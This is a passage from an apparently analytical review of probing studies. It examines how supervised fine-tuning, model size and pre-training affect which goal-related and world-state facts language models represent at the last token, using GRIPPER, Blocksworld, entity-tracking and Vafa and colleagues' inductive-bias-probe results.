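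The most informative row covers the contents of the nearby container, which a model can represent only by combining the agent's position with the objects' locations. In the fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues' probe scored 42.5 when given only the hidden states at the object's own tokens, and 92.1 when also given the last token's hidden state. So the fine-tuned model brings location information to the last token, but mainly for the container the agent can reach.

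### The goal–world gap

Li and colleagues report an average for each level of abstraction, but the averages overlap. The agent's location counts towards both the world-preserving and the Q*-preserving averages. For the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GRIPPER, location accounts for about 20 of the 30.6 points in the world-preserving average.

A cleaner measure uses only the facts that separate the two kinds of abstraction. Call it the goal–world gap:

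gap = (next object + next direction) / 2 − (current contents + desired contents + what to hold at the end) / 3

The first two facts determine the best next action. The other three belong to the world-preserving level but to neither goal-oriented level. Li and colleagues don't calculate this gap, but it can be computed from their published scores. For Llama 2 13B on GRIPPER, the gap is 14.5 − 7.1 = 7.4 before SFT and 85.7 − 8.2 = 77.4 after it (the figures are rounded).

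| Model | GRIPPER, before | GRIPPER, after | COOK, before | COOK, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 74.1 | −2.2 | 73.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.4 | 77.4 | −0.1 | 72.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.8 | 79.0 | 2.2 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6 | 79.8 | −0.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3-medium | 39.8 | 73.8 | – | – |

After SFT, every model had nearly the same gap. Before SFT, the gaps varied widely by both model and dataset. Mistral's was 31 on GRIPPER and only 2 on COOK. If a leaning towards goal-related facts were a stable property of these models before SFT, we would expect to see it on both datasets. But their success rates on COOK were only about 2%, and a model that isn't planning has no next object to represent.

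The change in the gap is safer evidence than its size. All-or-nothing scoring of container contents lowers the scores for the world facts, although the contents of the nearby container still reached 90.9 under this rule. The rule is the same before and after SFT, so it can't explain a rise of 70 points.

Almost all of the rise comes from the goal side. Across the nine before-and-after comparisons, the average for the three world facts never fell by more than 0.1, and in some it rose by several points.

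### Did fine-tuning wash anything out?

These results aren't evidence that SFT removed objects' current locations from the last token, because the probes found hardly any information about them there before SFT. In Llama 2 13B, the recovery rate for current locations at the last token was 3.5 before SFT and rose afterward. Across all five models, the highest score for current locations on GRIPPER before SFT was 8.3.

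The tokens that name the objects are a better place to look for erasure. In the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, the hidden states at those tokens gave recovery rates of 95.7 for the objects' current locations, 95.2 for their desired locations, and 100 for container names. Li and colleagues don't report the corresponding scores before SFT, but a recovery rate can't exceed 100, so SFT can't have lowered any of these scores by more than about 5 points, which rules out large-scale erasure in this model. The information was still present after the network had processed the description of the boxes, but most of it didn't reach the last token.

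But a score of 95 doesn't show that the model tracks the objects as they move. The prompt usually names an object right beside its container, so the hidden state needs to preserve only a local association. The probe itself may also account for part of the score, as it did in Liu's experiment with stories, where the elaborate decoder scored between 97.2% and 98.7% on five language models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A decoder that strong would hide most differences between models, including any moderate damage from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' probes were much simpler, but a high score after SFT is still better evidence that the information survives than that the model can use it.

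Models without fine-tuning also do not represent every object's location at the last token. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied base models on a related task with seven boxes. Each prompt describes what is in each box, lists objects that someone puts in, removes or moves, and stops partway through a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained one set of linear probes at that final "the" to read which box each object was in, and another set to read only whether each object was in the box named in that sentence.

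In CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, the probes for all boxes stayed below 0.3 accuracy on the objects mentioned in the prompt, where chance is about 0.12. The probes for the box in question reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. Tang and colleagues also probed the other tokens of the unfinished sentence and the full stop before it, but none worked better. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B didn't consistently encode the contents of all the boxes at the last token either.

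This closely resembles the pattern in the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, which carried forward the contents of the nearby container but little about the rest. SFT can't be the cause in Tang and colleagues' models. The tasks differ, since completing a sentence about one box requires retrieval rather than planning, and CodeLlama also gets most of the full answers wrong, even excluding the empty boxes. Still, the result makes it much less likely that fine-tuning caused the missing locations in the boxes task. Training to predict the next token may instead lead a model to retrieve only what that token requires.

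The clearest loss after SFT in Li and colleagues' data is in the names of the containers. In Phi-3-medium, the recovery rate for these names at the last token fell from 39.6 to 23.3. The rate fell in eight of the nine before-and-after comparisons, though usually by less than five points, and repeated runs varied by less than one point. Container names were also the least useful fact in the study, the only one that no level of abstraction needs.

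Li and colleagues tested the earlier tokens only in Llama 2 13B, where the names were still fully recoverable from them. We therefore can't tell whether Phi-3-medium erased the names or failed to carry them forward.

All of these comparisons involve one brief round of LoRA training. Longer training, or training that adjusts every weight, could do more damage.

### Changing what the task requires

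Li and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out whether the training data determines which facts reach the last token.

In ordinary GRIPPER puzzles, an object's colour is a distraction. In a variant called COLORGRIPPER, the desired arrangement specifies colours, and the agent can paint an object in the container beside it, provided the new colour is different from the old one. To know which paint actions are legal, the agent has to know which colours a nearby object doesn't have. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 13B on GRIPPER and another on COLORGRIPPER, then probed both:

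| Fact | Trained on GRIPPER | Trained on COLORGRIPPER |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Colours that a nearby object doesn't have | 0.0 | 37.7 |

Both copies started from the same weights, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning data. Even when colour mattered, the model represented a fact about the objects within reach, in roughly the form the painting rule uses, rather than the colour of every object. At 37.7, this new fact was still much harder to recover than the next object or its direction.

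This counts against the idea that pre-training alone fixes which facts a model will carry forward. It is consistent with a weaker idea, that pre-training gives a model a general tendency to carry forward whatever helps with the next output, and the task determines which facts help. Probing an untuned model on COLORGRIPPER prompts would have helped to distinguish these two ideas, but the comparison includes only the two fine-tuned copies.

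In the other experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether more exploration would produce a more general representation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on plans that included random legal moves unrelated to the goal. The average recovery rate fell from 87.8 to 72.1 at the π*-preserving level and from 73.0 to 63.3 at the Q*-preserving level. The world-preserving average also fell, from 30.6 to 27.4, even though a model trained on such detours can't rely on the best action alone and might be expected to represent more of the world.

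The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the agent's location makes up so much of that average. If the agent's location became harder to recover, the drop in its score could mask a small rise in the scores for distant containers. The averages do rule out a large shift towards the world-preserving level, since the goal-oriented facts still scored much higher even with detours in the training data.

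### The "before" models were not base models

An appendix to Li and colleagues' paper lists the exact releases of the models that they call pre-trained:

- Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-2-13b-chat
- Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2
- Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct and Phi-3-medium-4k-instruct
- Pythia-70m

Pythia-70m is the only base model, and the study includes no fine-tuned version of it. The researchers also trained a network of the same design, but they started from random weights instead of Pythia-70m's. So every before-and-after comparison is between an instruct model and the same model after a second round of fine-tuning.

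This limits the conclusions about washing out in both directions. Suppose the base version of Llama 2 13B carried object locations to the last token with a recovery rate of 30, and chat training reduced this to 3.5. Fine-tuning would then have washed out a pre-trained representation before the first measurement. Or suppose the base version carried nothing about the next object, and chat training raised its recovery rate to 11.6. Then even the small goal–world gap before SFT would be a product of fine-tuning. The published scores are consistent with either case, and also with chat training having changed nothing.

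The same uncertainty affects comparisons between the models before SFT. Mistral's gap on GRIPPER was then four times as large as Llama 2 13B's, but the developers had used different pre-training data and had already fine-tuned their models differently, so we can't attribute the difference to either stage.

The difference in prompts is a smaller complication. Before SFT, the models needed two solved puzzles in the prompt, each with its own objects and containers. The hidden state at the end of such a prompt may contain traces of all three puzzles, which could make any one fact harder to decode. Some of the rise after SFT may therefore come from removing the solved puzzles from the prompt.

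The comparison shows only that a light round of SFT on a planning task made goal-related facts much easier to recover from models that were already instruction-tuned, and that it removed little that the probes could detect.

Researchers in this area often start from a chat model. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned every weight of two chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The fine-tuned models solved 61% and 63% of the hardest puzzles, respectively. The researchers probed the models on 400 puzzles that the fine-tuned models had solved. When a model was about to choose a block, its middle and upper layers already encoded some of the next few choices. The current positions of the blocks were also readable, but less so as the plan went on.

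These results suggest that a fine-tuned planner represents more than its immediate next action, which agrees with the rise in "containers still to visit" in the boxes task. The models had been through two rounds of fine-tuning, so the results can't show which stage produced the look-ahead.

### Blocksworld and Logistics

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) reached a more optimistic view of what SFT does for a model's representation of the world. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-instruct with LoRA on Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks and on a simplified version of Logistics, in which an airplane carries packages between cities. Prompts and plans used a formal notation instead of ordinary sentences.

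They used three kinds of training plan:

- *Optimal plans* came from a standard planning program.
- *Random walks* took a few valid actions at random and then treated wherever they ended up as the goal.
- *Random walk++* plans did the same but never returned to a state they had already visited, so they covered more of the possible states.

Emami and colleagues used the same number of plans of each kind. For all three kinds, between 97% and 100% of the models' plans reached the goal on new puzzles of the same size.

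To test the models' knowledge of the rules, the researchers cut off a model-written plan at a random step and added each possible next action in turn, valid or invalid. They averaged the hidden states over the added action's tokens and used a linear probe to separate valid actions from invalid ones. Because invalid actions often made up more than 90% of the cases, they scored the probes with F1, which is high only when a probe finds most of the valid actions with few false alarms. From the middle layers upwards, F1 was close to 1.0 after all three kinds of training.

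Probes for facts about the puzzle's state gave mixed results, which Emami and colleagues present only for models trained on random walks. In Blocksworld, the probes detected almost perfectly whether the robot arm was empty, but they did poorly on whether one particular block was on another. In Logistics, a package's location was the hardest fact to detect. The researchers point out that the easier facts involved fewer objects and that the balance of true and false labels may explain part of the difference.

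The perfect score for the empty arm may have a simpler explanation. The probe read the tokens of the added action and predicted whether the arm would be empty afterwards. In Blocksworld, a valid "pick-up" or "unstack" always leaves the arm holding a block, and a valid "put-down" or "stack" always leaves it empty. A probe could therefore succeed using only the action's name, even if the model kept track of nothing. Whether block 3 is on block 5 usually depends on the whole history, and the probes did poorly on facts of this kind.

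On this reading, the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, probes recovered the information the model needs to judge an action more reliably than the full arrangement of objects. These two kinds of information overlap in Blocksworld, because whether one block is on another is part of the arrangement and also determines which actions are valid.

### No measurement before fine-tuning

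Emami and colleagues write that SFT enables models to encode action validity, but they report no probe of Gemma before they fine-tuned it. The high scores after all three kinds of training could mean that SFT taught the same thing each time, or that Gemma already encoded validity just as well before SFT. Probing Gemma before fine-tuning still wouldn't have shown what came from pre-training, because it was an instruct release.

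*What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) provides the untuned side of the comparison, testing seven language models without fine-tuning them on planning. In one experiment, a model read a starting state and a list of actions and had to describe the resulting state. Across five kinds of puzzle, GPT-4 was right 69% of the time, Llama-3-70B-Instruct 39%, and the others between 11% and 26%. In another experiment, a model had to choose the one valid action out of four. GPT-4 scored 71%, Llama 3 57%, and the rest between 21% and 34%, near the 25% expected from guessing.

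Models that scored low on these questions may still have had the information internally. Hirsch and colleagues looked only at written answers, and Emami and colleagues' results show how far answers and hidden states can diverge. Gemma wasn't among the seven models Hirsch and colleagues tested, and a weak answer from Llama 2 can't replace a probe of Gemma before SFT.

### Why random data seems to help in one study and not in the other

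Emami and colleagues found the divergence when they looked at the probabilities the models gave to each action. They counted a test plan as a success if, at the chosen step, every valid action had a higher average token probability than every invalid one. The following averages cover both puzzles, along with versions of the models that wrote out the state between actions:

| Training data | Plans where all valid actions ranked first |
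|---|---|
| Random walks | about 81% |
| Random walk++ | about 29% |
| Optimal plans | about 9% |

The researchers conclude that broader coverage of the possible states makes recovery of the world model more accurate. The boxes experiment measured something different, so this conclusion does not directly conflict with its result that adding random moves made no fact about the world easier to recover on average.

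Suppose a state has three valid actions, one of which is best. In random-walk data, any of the three may come next, so a model keeps its loss low by giving each a substantial probability and invalid actions almost none. A model that does this scores well on the ranking test. In optimal plans, only the best action comes next. The loss treats the other two valid actions the same as invalid ones, so training doesn't push the model to rank them higher. We could therefore expect a score of 9% from a model that has learned its training data well, whatever it represents internally.

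The result for random walk++ supports this explanation. Those plans cover more states than ordinary random walks, but training on them led to scores 52 points lower, so greater coverage can't explain the difference. Emami and colleagues suggest the likely cause is that these plans leave out valid actions that lead back to an earlier state, so the model learns to give some valid actions a low probability. The probes could still tell valid from invalid actions almost perfectly after every kind of training, which suggests that the choice of data mainly changed what the models output.

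The position of the probe also matters. In the boxes task, the probe reads the hidden state before the model writes the next action, whereas Emami and colleagues supply an action and read the hidden states at its tokens. The network can then compare that action with the earlier text and look up the blocks it names. A model that represents very little about distant objects just before choosing an action could still detect that "pick up block 4" is invalid once it has read those words.

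Differences between the probes probably matter less. Emami and colleagues used linear probes, while Li and colleagues used two-layer probes but got nearly the same scores with a single layer. Li and colleagues also failed to find the world facts even though their probes were stronger. If probe strength explained the disagreement, we would expect the weaker probes to miss those facts instead.

The data also differed. The suboptimal plans in the boxes task mixed useful actions with detours, whereas a random walk has no goal until it ends. Perhaps a few detours weren't enough to raise the recovery of object locations, and purely random data would have done so. Emami and colleagues can't settle this with their results, because they report probes for state facts only after random-walk training. A comparison with the models trained on optimal plans would have tested the same question as the boxes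 experiment.

The models that ranked valid actions best were also not the best planners on larger puzzles. Emami and colleagues tested the Blocksworld models on problems with six to ten blocks, more than any in their training data. With six blocks, the models trained on optimal plans reached the goal 59% of the time and those trained on random walk++ plans 53%. The models trained on ordinary random walks had learned to take valid actions and stop at the goal on small puzzles. With six blocks, 72% of their plans contained only valid actions, but none reached the goal. Linear probes still predicted action validity well in all three groups.

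## Comparing models of different size and pre-training quality without fine-tuning on the task

A developer can also get a model that plans better by building a larger network or pre-training it on more or better text. Li and colleagues also compared models that differed in these ways, giving each only two solved puzzles in the prompt to learn from. They concluded that better pre-training has much the same effect as fine-tuning, in that more capable models represent more goal-related facts at the last token but little more about the rest of the world. If so, the preference for goal-related facts exists before any fine-tuning on the task.

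### From Pythia-70m to Phi-3

Pythia-70m is a tiny base model with 70 million parameters (weights). Li and colleagues compared it with two instruct models from Microsoft, Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and Phi-3-medium. They label Phi-3-medium "17b", but it has 14 billion. These are the recovery rates on GRIPPER:

| Fact | Pythia-70m | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next object | 15.1 | 24.8 | 59.7 |
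| Next object | 0.0 | 30.6 | 36.9 |
| Containers still to visit | 0.4 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Contents of the nearby container | 15.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Agent's location | 3.7 | 57.2 | 75.7 |
| What the agent holds now | 28.7 | 33.1 | 28.7 |
| Current contents of each container | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Desired contents of each container | 6.3 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| What the agent should hold at the end | 0.6 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
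| Container names | 17.8 | 31.4 | 39.6 |
| *Goal–world gap* | *3.2* | *20.2* | *39.8* |

The goal–world gap doubles from the smaller Phi-3 model to the larger one, while the score for the containers' current contents stays near 8, as Li and colleagues describe. Other scores fit their conclusion less well. They write that the larger model improves only on goal-related facts, but its score for container names is 8 points higher, even though the goal doesn't depend on the names. That is a bigger rise than for the next object (6 points). The score for the nearby container's contents didn't change, although those contents matter for judging the next action.

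The direction of the next object accounts for 17.5 of the 19.5 points of extra gap in Phi-3-medium. A probe can partly guess direction from the agent's location, since an agent at the left end of the row never needs to go left. The network that Li and colleagues trained from scratch had a recovery rate of 93.2 for location and 53.9 for direction, but only 3.5 for the next object. So a probe can do fairly well on direction even when the hidden state barely identifies the object. Phi-3-medium may owe some of its direction score to a better record of the agent's location, but probably not all of it, because Mistral 7B scored about the same as Phi-3-mini on location, at 59.0, and much higher on direction, at 46.3.

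The flat scores for container contents may also hide some improvement, because of the all-or-nothing scoring.

Pythia-70m is an awkward starting point for this comparison. It has six layers and hidden states of only 512 numbers (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). Li and colleagues read the sixth layer from the end and mention no exception for small models. In a six-layer network, that is the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. But the network trained from scratch also had six layers and scored 93.2 on location, so neither size nor the choice of layer fully explains Pythia's low scores. Pythia-70m is also the only one of the three pre-trained models without instruction tuning, which could account for part of the jump in scores to Phi-3-mini.

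### Mistral and Llama don't follow the trend

The study also measured four other models before fine-tuning them. Here are all seven, in order of their gap on GRIPPER:

| Model | Parameters | Goal–world gap | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.07 billion | 3.2 | not reported |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 6.1 | 3.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 7.4 | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 18.6 | 10.4% |
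| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 20.2 | not reported |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 30.8 | 2.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 39.8 | 18.8% |

Size alone doesn't predict the gap. Phi-3-mini has less than a third of Llama 2 13B's parameters but nearly three times its gap. Between the two Llama 2 models, which share a developer and generation, almost doubling the size added about one point to the gap.

Task success doesn't predict the gap either. Mistral has the second-largest gap but solved the fewest puzzles of any model with a published score. This can happen because solving a puzzle takes a whole correct plan, while the gap concerns only the next step. A model with an independent 50% chance of getting each action right would solve about 6% of four-action puzzles. Still, Mistral is a counterexample to Li and colleagues' remark that models with near-random performance fail to preserve any kind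 of abstraction efficiently.

I think the fairest reading of these numbers is weaker than the published one.

Even before fine-tuning on the task, some models carry far more goal-related information than others, and the model that plans most successfully carries the most. These results don't establish that better pre-training is the cause.

### What "better pre-training" could mean

Developers can improve pre-training by using more text, filtering it more strictly, including more computer code, or adding synthetic text written by other models. Pythia-70m and the Phi-3 models differ in their data, network size and later instruction tuning, so we can't tell from these three models which difference mattered.

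Biderman and colleagues built the Pythia models so that researchers could change one thing at a time. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. The team also released 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Comparing sizes at the same checkpoint isolates the effect of size, and comparing checkpoints of one model shows the effect of further training.

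Pythia also allows one test of filtering. Biderman and colleagues trained a second set of models on the same collection with near-duplicate documents removed, and found no clear benefit on standard language benchmarks. Stricter quality filtering could have a different effect, and removing near-duplicates could still affect other measures, such as the goal–world gap.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses OLMo-2, another open model family with public checkpoints, as a separate check on results from Pythia. It doesn't treat OLMo-2 as a further point on Pythia's size scale, because the two families differ in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimizer and training schedule. By that standard, Pythia-70m and Phi-3 shouldn't be treated as points on the same size scale either.

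The mix of pre-training text matters in ways that "quality" doesn't capture. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared pre-training mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. More code went with better scores on some benchmarks and worse on others, sometimes within the same category, and the paper warns that effects in small models may not carry over to larger ones. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) divided a fixed training budget between single facts, such as what one action does to one state, and worked chains of reasoning. Tasks with longer chains needed a larger share of single facts, because each long chain uses more of the budget, leaving less to cover the facts it relies on.

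### Code and keeping track of objects

Code is the type of training data most obviously related to the box task, because a program keeps changing the values of its variables and a model has to track those values to predict the next line. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared models with versions of the same models trained further on code. It used the same seven-box task as Tang and colleagues, with up to 12 operations in each prompt, but the model had to list what every box held after the operations.

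They separately scored the boxes that no operation had affected, because a model can answer those by copying from the description. The original Llama 7B answered correctly for 97.9% of the unaffected boxes but only 4.3% of the others.

Code training helped most in the larger models and in those with the most of it. Code Llama 13B and 70B, trained on 500 billion extra tokens, did consistently better than Llama 2 on boxes whose contents had changed. DeepSeek-Coder 7B, trained on 2 trillion extra tokens, also did consistently better than DeepSeek on these boxes. The gains for Code Llama 7B and CodeGemma 8B were small.

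These code models had also received more training. Kim and colleagues' tests of mathematical text partly control for this, because further training on mathematics brought little or no gain. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama 34B further trained on mathematics, scored 47.9% on changed boxes, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. But some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, and the larger ones were used on models already trained on code. The evidence therefore favours code as a contributor, but does not fully separate its effect from that of the amount of training.

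A model can get better at answering questions about the boxes without representing more of the world state at the last token. In CodeLlama-13B, Tang and colleagues found little information at that token beyond the contents of the box named in the prompt. Their probes recovered that box's earlier contents from about the same layers as its final contents, which suggests that the model combined the operations in parallel rather than one by one.

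This offers another explanation for the flat scores in the boxes task. Phi-3-medium might be much better than Pythia-70m at determining what a distant crate contains, but still not move the answer to a token where the prompt doesn't require it.

### Following one model through pre-training

Researchers can use checkpoints to study the amount of training without changing the size of the network. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with prompts that paired six entities with six tasks, added some distracting words, and asked for the task of one entity. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to read the answer from a middle layer at the last token.

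In the Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose during pre-training and ended between 0.65 and 0.71. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it stayed close to chance (0.167). All the models were trained on the same text, so the difference in accuracy comes from their size.

Probes could often read the information before the model could use it. In a separate set of 400 trials, Pythia-1.4B answered 70 correctly after 1,000 training steps and 128 at the end of training. Over the same period, the share of its wrong answers in which a probe found the right task rose from 23% to 83%. Probes on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 13 billion parameters also improved during pre-training, but Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't release the code for those probes, so others can't check how they chose the layers.

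This is better evidence than the Phi-3 comparison that pre-training itself makes facts from the prompt easier to read at the last token. However, the probes looked only for the fact that the prompt asked about, which is the counterpart of the next object in the boxes task. To find out whether pre-training favours such facts over others, researchers would also have to probe the five pairings that the prompt didn't ask about.

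More training doesn't always make up for a small network. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and 7B on prompts where the correct label either recurred or appeared only once. Both models could copy a recurring label at the earliest checkpoint tested. The 7B model could retrieve a label that appeared only once by 630 billion tokens of training, but the 1B model still couldn't after 4 trillion. Pythia-1.4B stayed at chance throughout.

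A model's preferences can also change during training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found in controlled experiments that models learning to compare entities went through a phase of relying on how often each name occurs in text. The uneven frequency of names in the training data produced this phase. If larger models' preferences develop similarly, a base model's preferences will depend partly on when its developer stopped training it.

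### Does state tracking improve with size?

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested models on short stories about someone tidying a room. After each story, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations, one in which the character picks up an object from where it really is and one in which the character picks it up from somewhere else. Guessing would be right half the time.

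In the Pythia series, accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. People scored 79.3% on a similar choice, about the same as Pythia-410m. Replacing the names of familiar objects with invented words changed accuracy by less than 3 points, so the models weren't just relying on which objects usually go in which containers.

Some of the easier stories may allow a shortcut. In the paper's examples of the two simplest levels, the wrong continuation mentions more containers that are absent from the story than the right one does, so a model could often choose correctly by favouring words it has already seen. This shortcut helps less on the harder stories, and the smaller models did worse on them.

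Pythia-410m therefore looks as good as a person in this study, while Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe found almost nothing in it. The tests differ in the number of things to remember, the distracting text and the method of measurement, so a claim that state tracking "appears" at a certain size holds only for a particular test. For the boxes, the more useful result is that Pythia-70m was barely above chance even on these simple stories. Its hidden states in the planning task were probably empty because it generally can't follow the situation, so they reveal little about what it prefers to represent.

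Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, studied how smaller models get their answers. Within the GPT-2 family, larger models were more accurate at tracking objects moved between boxes. In the largest GPT-2 model, the parts that mattered most attended to the destination named in the last relevant move. This resembles the retrieval that Tang and colleagues found in much larger models.

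Another of their tasks used an abstract machine that moves between lettered states, with prompts such as "Take action M, go to state b". Accuracy generally rose as the sequences got longer. Longer sequences should make the state harder to track, but they also repeat more action–state pairs, which a model can copy. After examining the network's internal activity, the researchers concluded that the models were most likely matching patterns. Larger models didn't always do better here either. A 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories did worse than a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

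Larger models can thus score better because they retrieve or copy better, even if they don't represent the world more fully at the last token or have a stronger leaning towards goals.

### A shift towards the next action within a single run

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a model's focus can change while it works on one problem, whereas the comparisons above all treat focus as fixed by training. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, move one step at a time through grids with walls towards a goal square. They did not fine-tune the model on the task, and the prompt showed the whole grid.

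They recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and again just before the model gave its action. One probe predicted what was in a square from a hidden state and the square's coordinates. Before reasoning, a two-layer probe was right about 75% of the time. The map it recovered nearly always marked the goal correctly, but often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. After reasoning, accuracy fell to 60%.

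A second probe predicted the model's next ten actions at once. Its accuracy on the first action rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after, where guessing would give 25%. For sequences of five or more actions, the probe was more accurate on the hidden states from before reasoning, although it got all of the first five right only 7.3% of the time (guessing would give 0.1%). During reasoning, the hidden states shifted from encoding a rough map and a longer plan towards encoding the immediate next step, while the model's weights stayed the same.

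The lower map score doesn't mean that the model had lost the map, because the grid was still in the prompt and later steps could read it again. The probes also missed information that the model clearly had. Arghal and colleagues note that after reasoning, the model gives its chosen action a probability close to 1, yet the probe identified that action only two-thirds of the time. When they altered these hidden states one layer at a time, the model's actions didn't change, so it's unclear whether the model uses the information the probes read there.

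On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the map that the probe recovered, so many of its errors may come from representing the grid incorrectly. When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. GPT-OSS-20B has been through extensive training after pre-training, so neither this tendency nor the shift during reasoning can be attributed to pre-training alone.

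In the box puzzle, this shift can be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model might have selected its next action by the end of the prompt, when an untuned model has not yet determined the task. A probe at the last prompt token would then find a stronger goal focus in the fine-tuned model, even if the untuned model would reach the same focus a few sentences later.

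## Small models trained from scratch, where pre-training itself is varied

Released models differ in many ways at once, so a difference between their hidden states rarely has one clear cause. Researchers who train a small network from random weights can change only its data or only its objective, and attribute any resulting difference in representation to that change. But they have to work with small networks and artificial worlds, such as simulated orbits, puzzles and maps. In these studies, "pre-training" means the first stage of training, and its data may look nothing like internet text.

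### The inductive bias probe

The random-label experiment that Vafa and colleagues ran on Othello boards was one use of a general method, which they call the inductive bias probe. They infer a model's inductive bias from the way it extrapolates from small sets of examples. For planetary orbits, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose the description of the state that they want to test for. In Newtonian mechanics, this is the masses of the planet and the sun, their relative position and their relative velocity, which together determine the rest of the orbit.
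2. They make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. Each example pairs part of an orbit with a number. Within one dataset, that number is always the same weighted sum of the state variables, but the weights differ between datasets.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the pre-trained model on each dataset.
4. They run all 100 copies on the same held-out orbits and record the predictions.
5. For each pair of held-out inputs, they measure how similar the predictions are across the copies.

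For orbits, the measure of similarity is

Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E_D[(m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²]

Here m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, and E_D is the average over datasets. A value near 0 means the copies gave the two inputs nearly the same prediction, whatever the dataset.

The researchers then do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state variables. If the pre-trained model generalises by Newtonian state, it should treat any two inputs as being as similar as the oracle does, and a plot of its similarities against the oracle's should follow a 45-degree line. The method doesn't score the predictions for accuracy, because more than one rule can fit 100 examples.

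### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) above 0.9999. But its results on the inductive bias probe were far from the 45-degree line. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

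The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. They then took five samples of its predictions and ran a symbolic regression on each, which searches for the formula that best fits the data. The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance. When they gave a simple model the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

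The predictions seem to have followed no simple law. Vafa and colleagues go further and write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That claim is harder to support, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned model, and a search over sines, cosines and exponentials will fit some odd formula to any scattered set of predictions.

The results were still poor in a second experiment, in which the researchers pre-trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave each fine-tuned copy two labelled points from every orbit it had to extrapolate. This largely answers the possible objection that the first model had little means of inferring a planet's mass, since that mass hardly affects the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun.

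### Why fine-tuning can measure an earlier preference

Fine-tuning can measure a preference that existed beforehand because the targets vary at random from one dataset to the next, while the starting weights, the architecture and the training procedure stay the same. If the fine-tuned copies keep treating the same two inputs alike across datasets, no single dataset can be the reason. Training another set of copies from random weights then separates the effect of pre-training from that of the architecture.

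In all the datasets, the targets depend only on the true state. This can only push the copies towards generalising by state, so failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it.

Reading hidden states gives less direct evidence of a preference. A hidden state may contain several descriptions of the same situation, and a successful probe doesn't show which one the model will build on when it learns something new. A probe's score can also depend on how the researcher describes the state. Vafa and colleagues point out that linear probes on Othello models gave different results depending on whether researchers described the board in absolute terms or relative to the player whose turn it was. For worlds with a finite number of states, the inductive bias probe uses only whether two states are the same, so its result doesn't depend on how the states are described.

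The scores depend on how much fine-tuning data each copy gets. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer scored 0.363 for telling different boards apart, and with 500 it scored 0.853. Pre-training can also be useful to a model that scores low. It made the Othello transformer worse at telling boards apart on this test, but after fine-tuning to judge which colour had more tiles, the model reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights.

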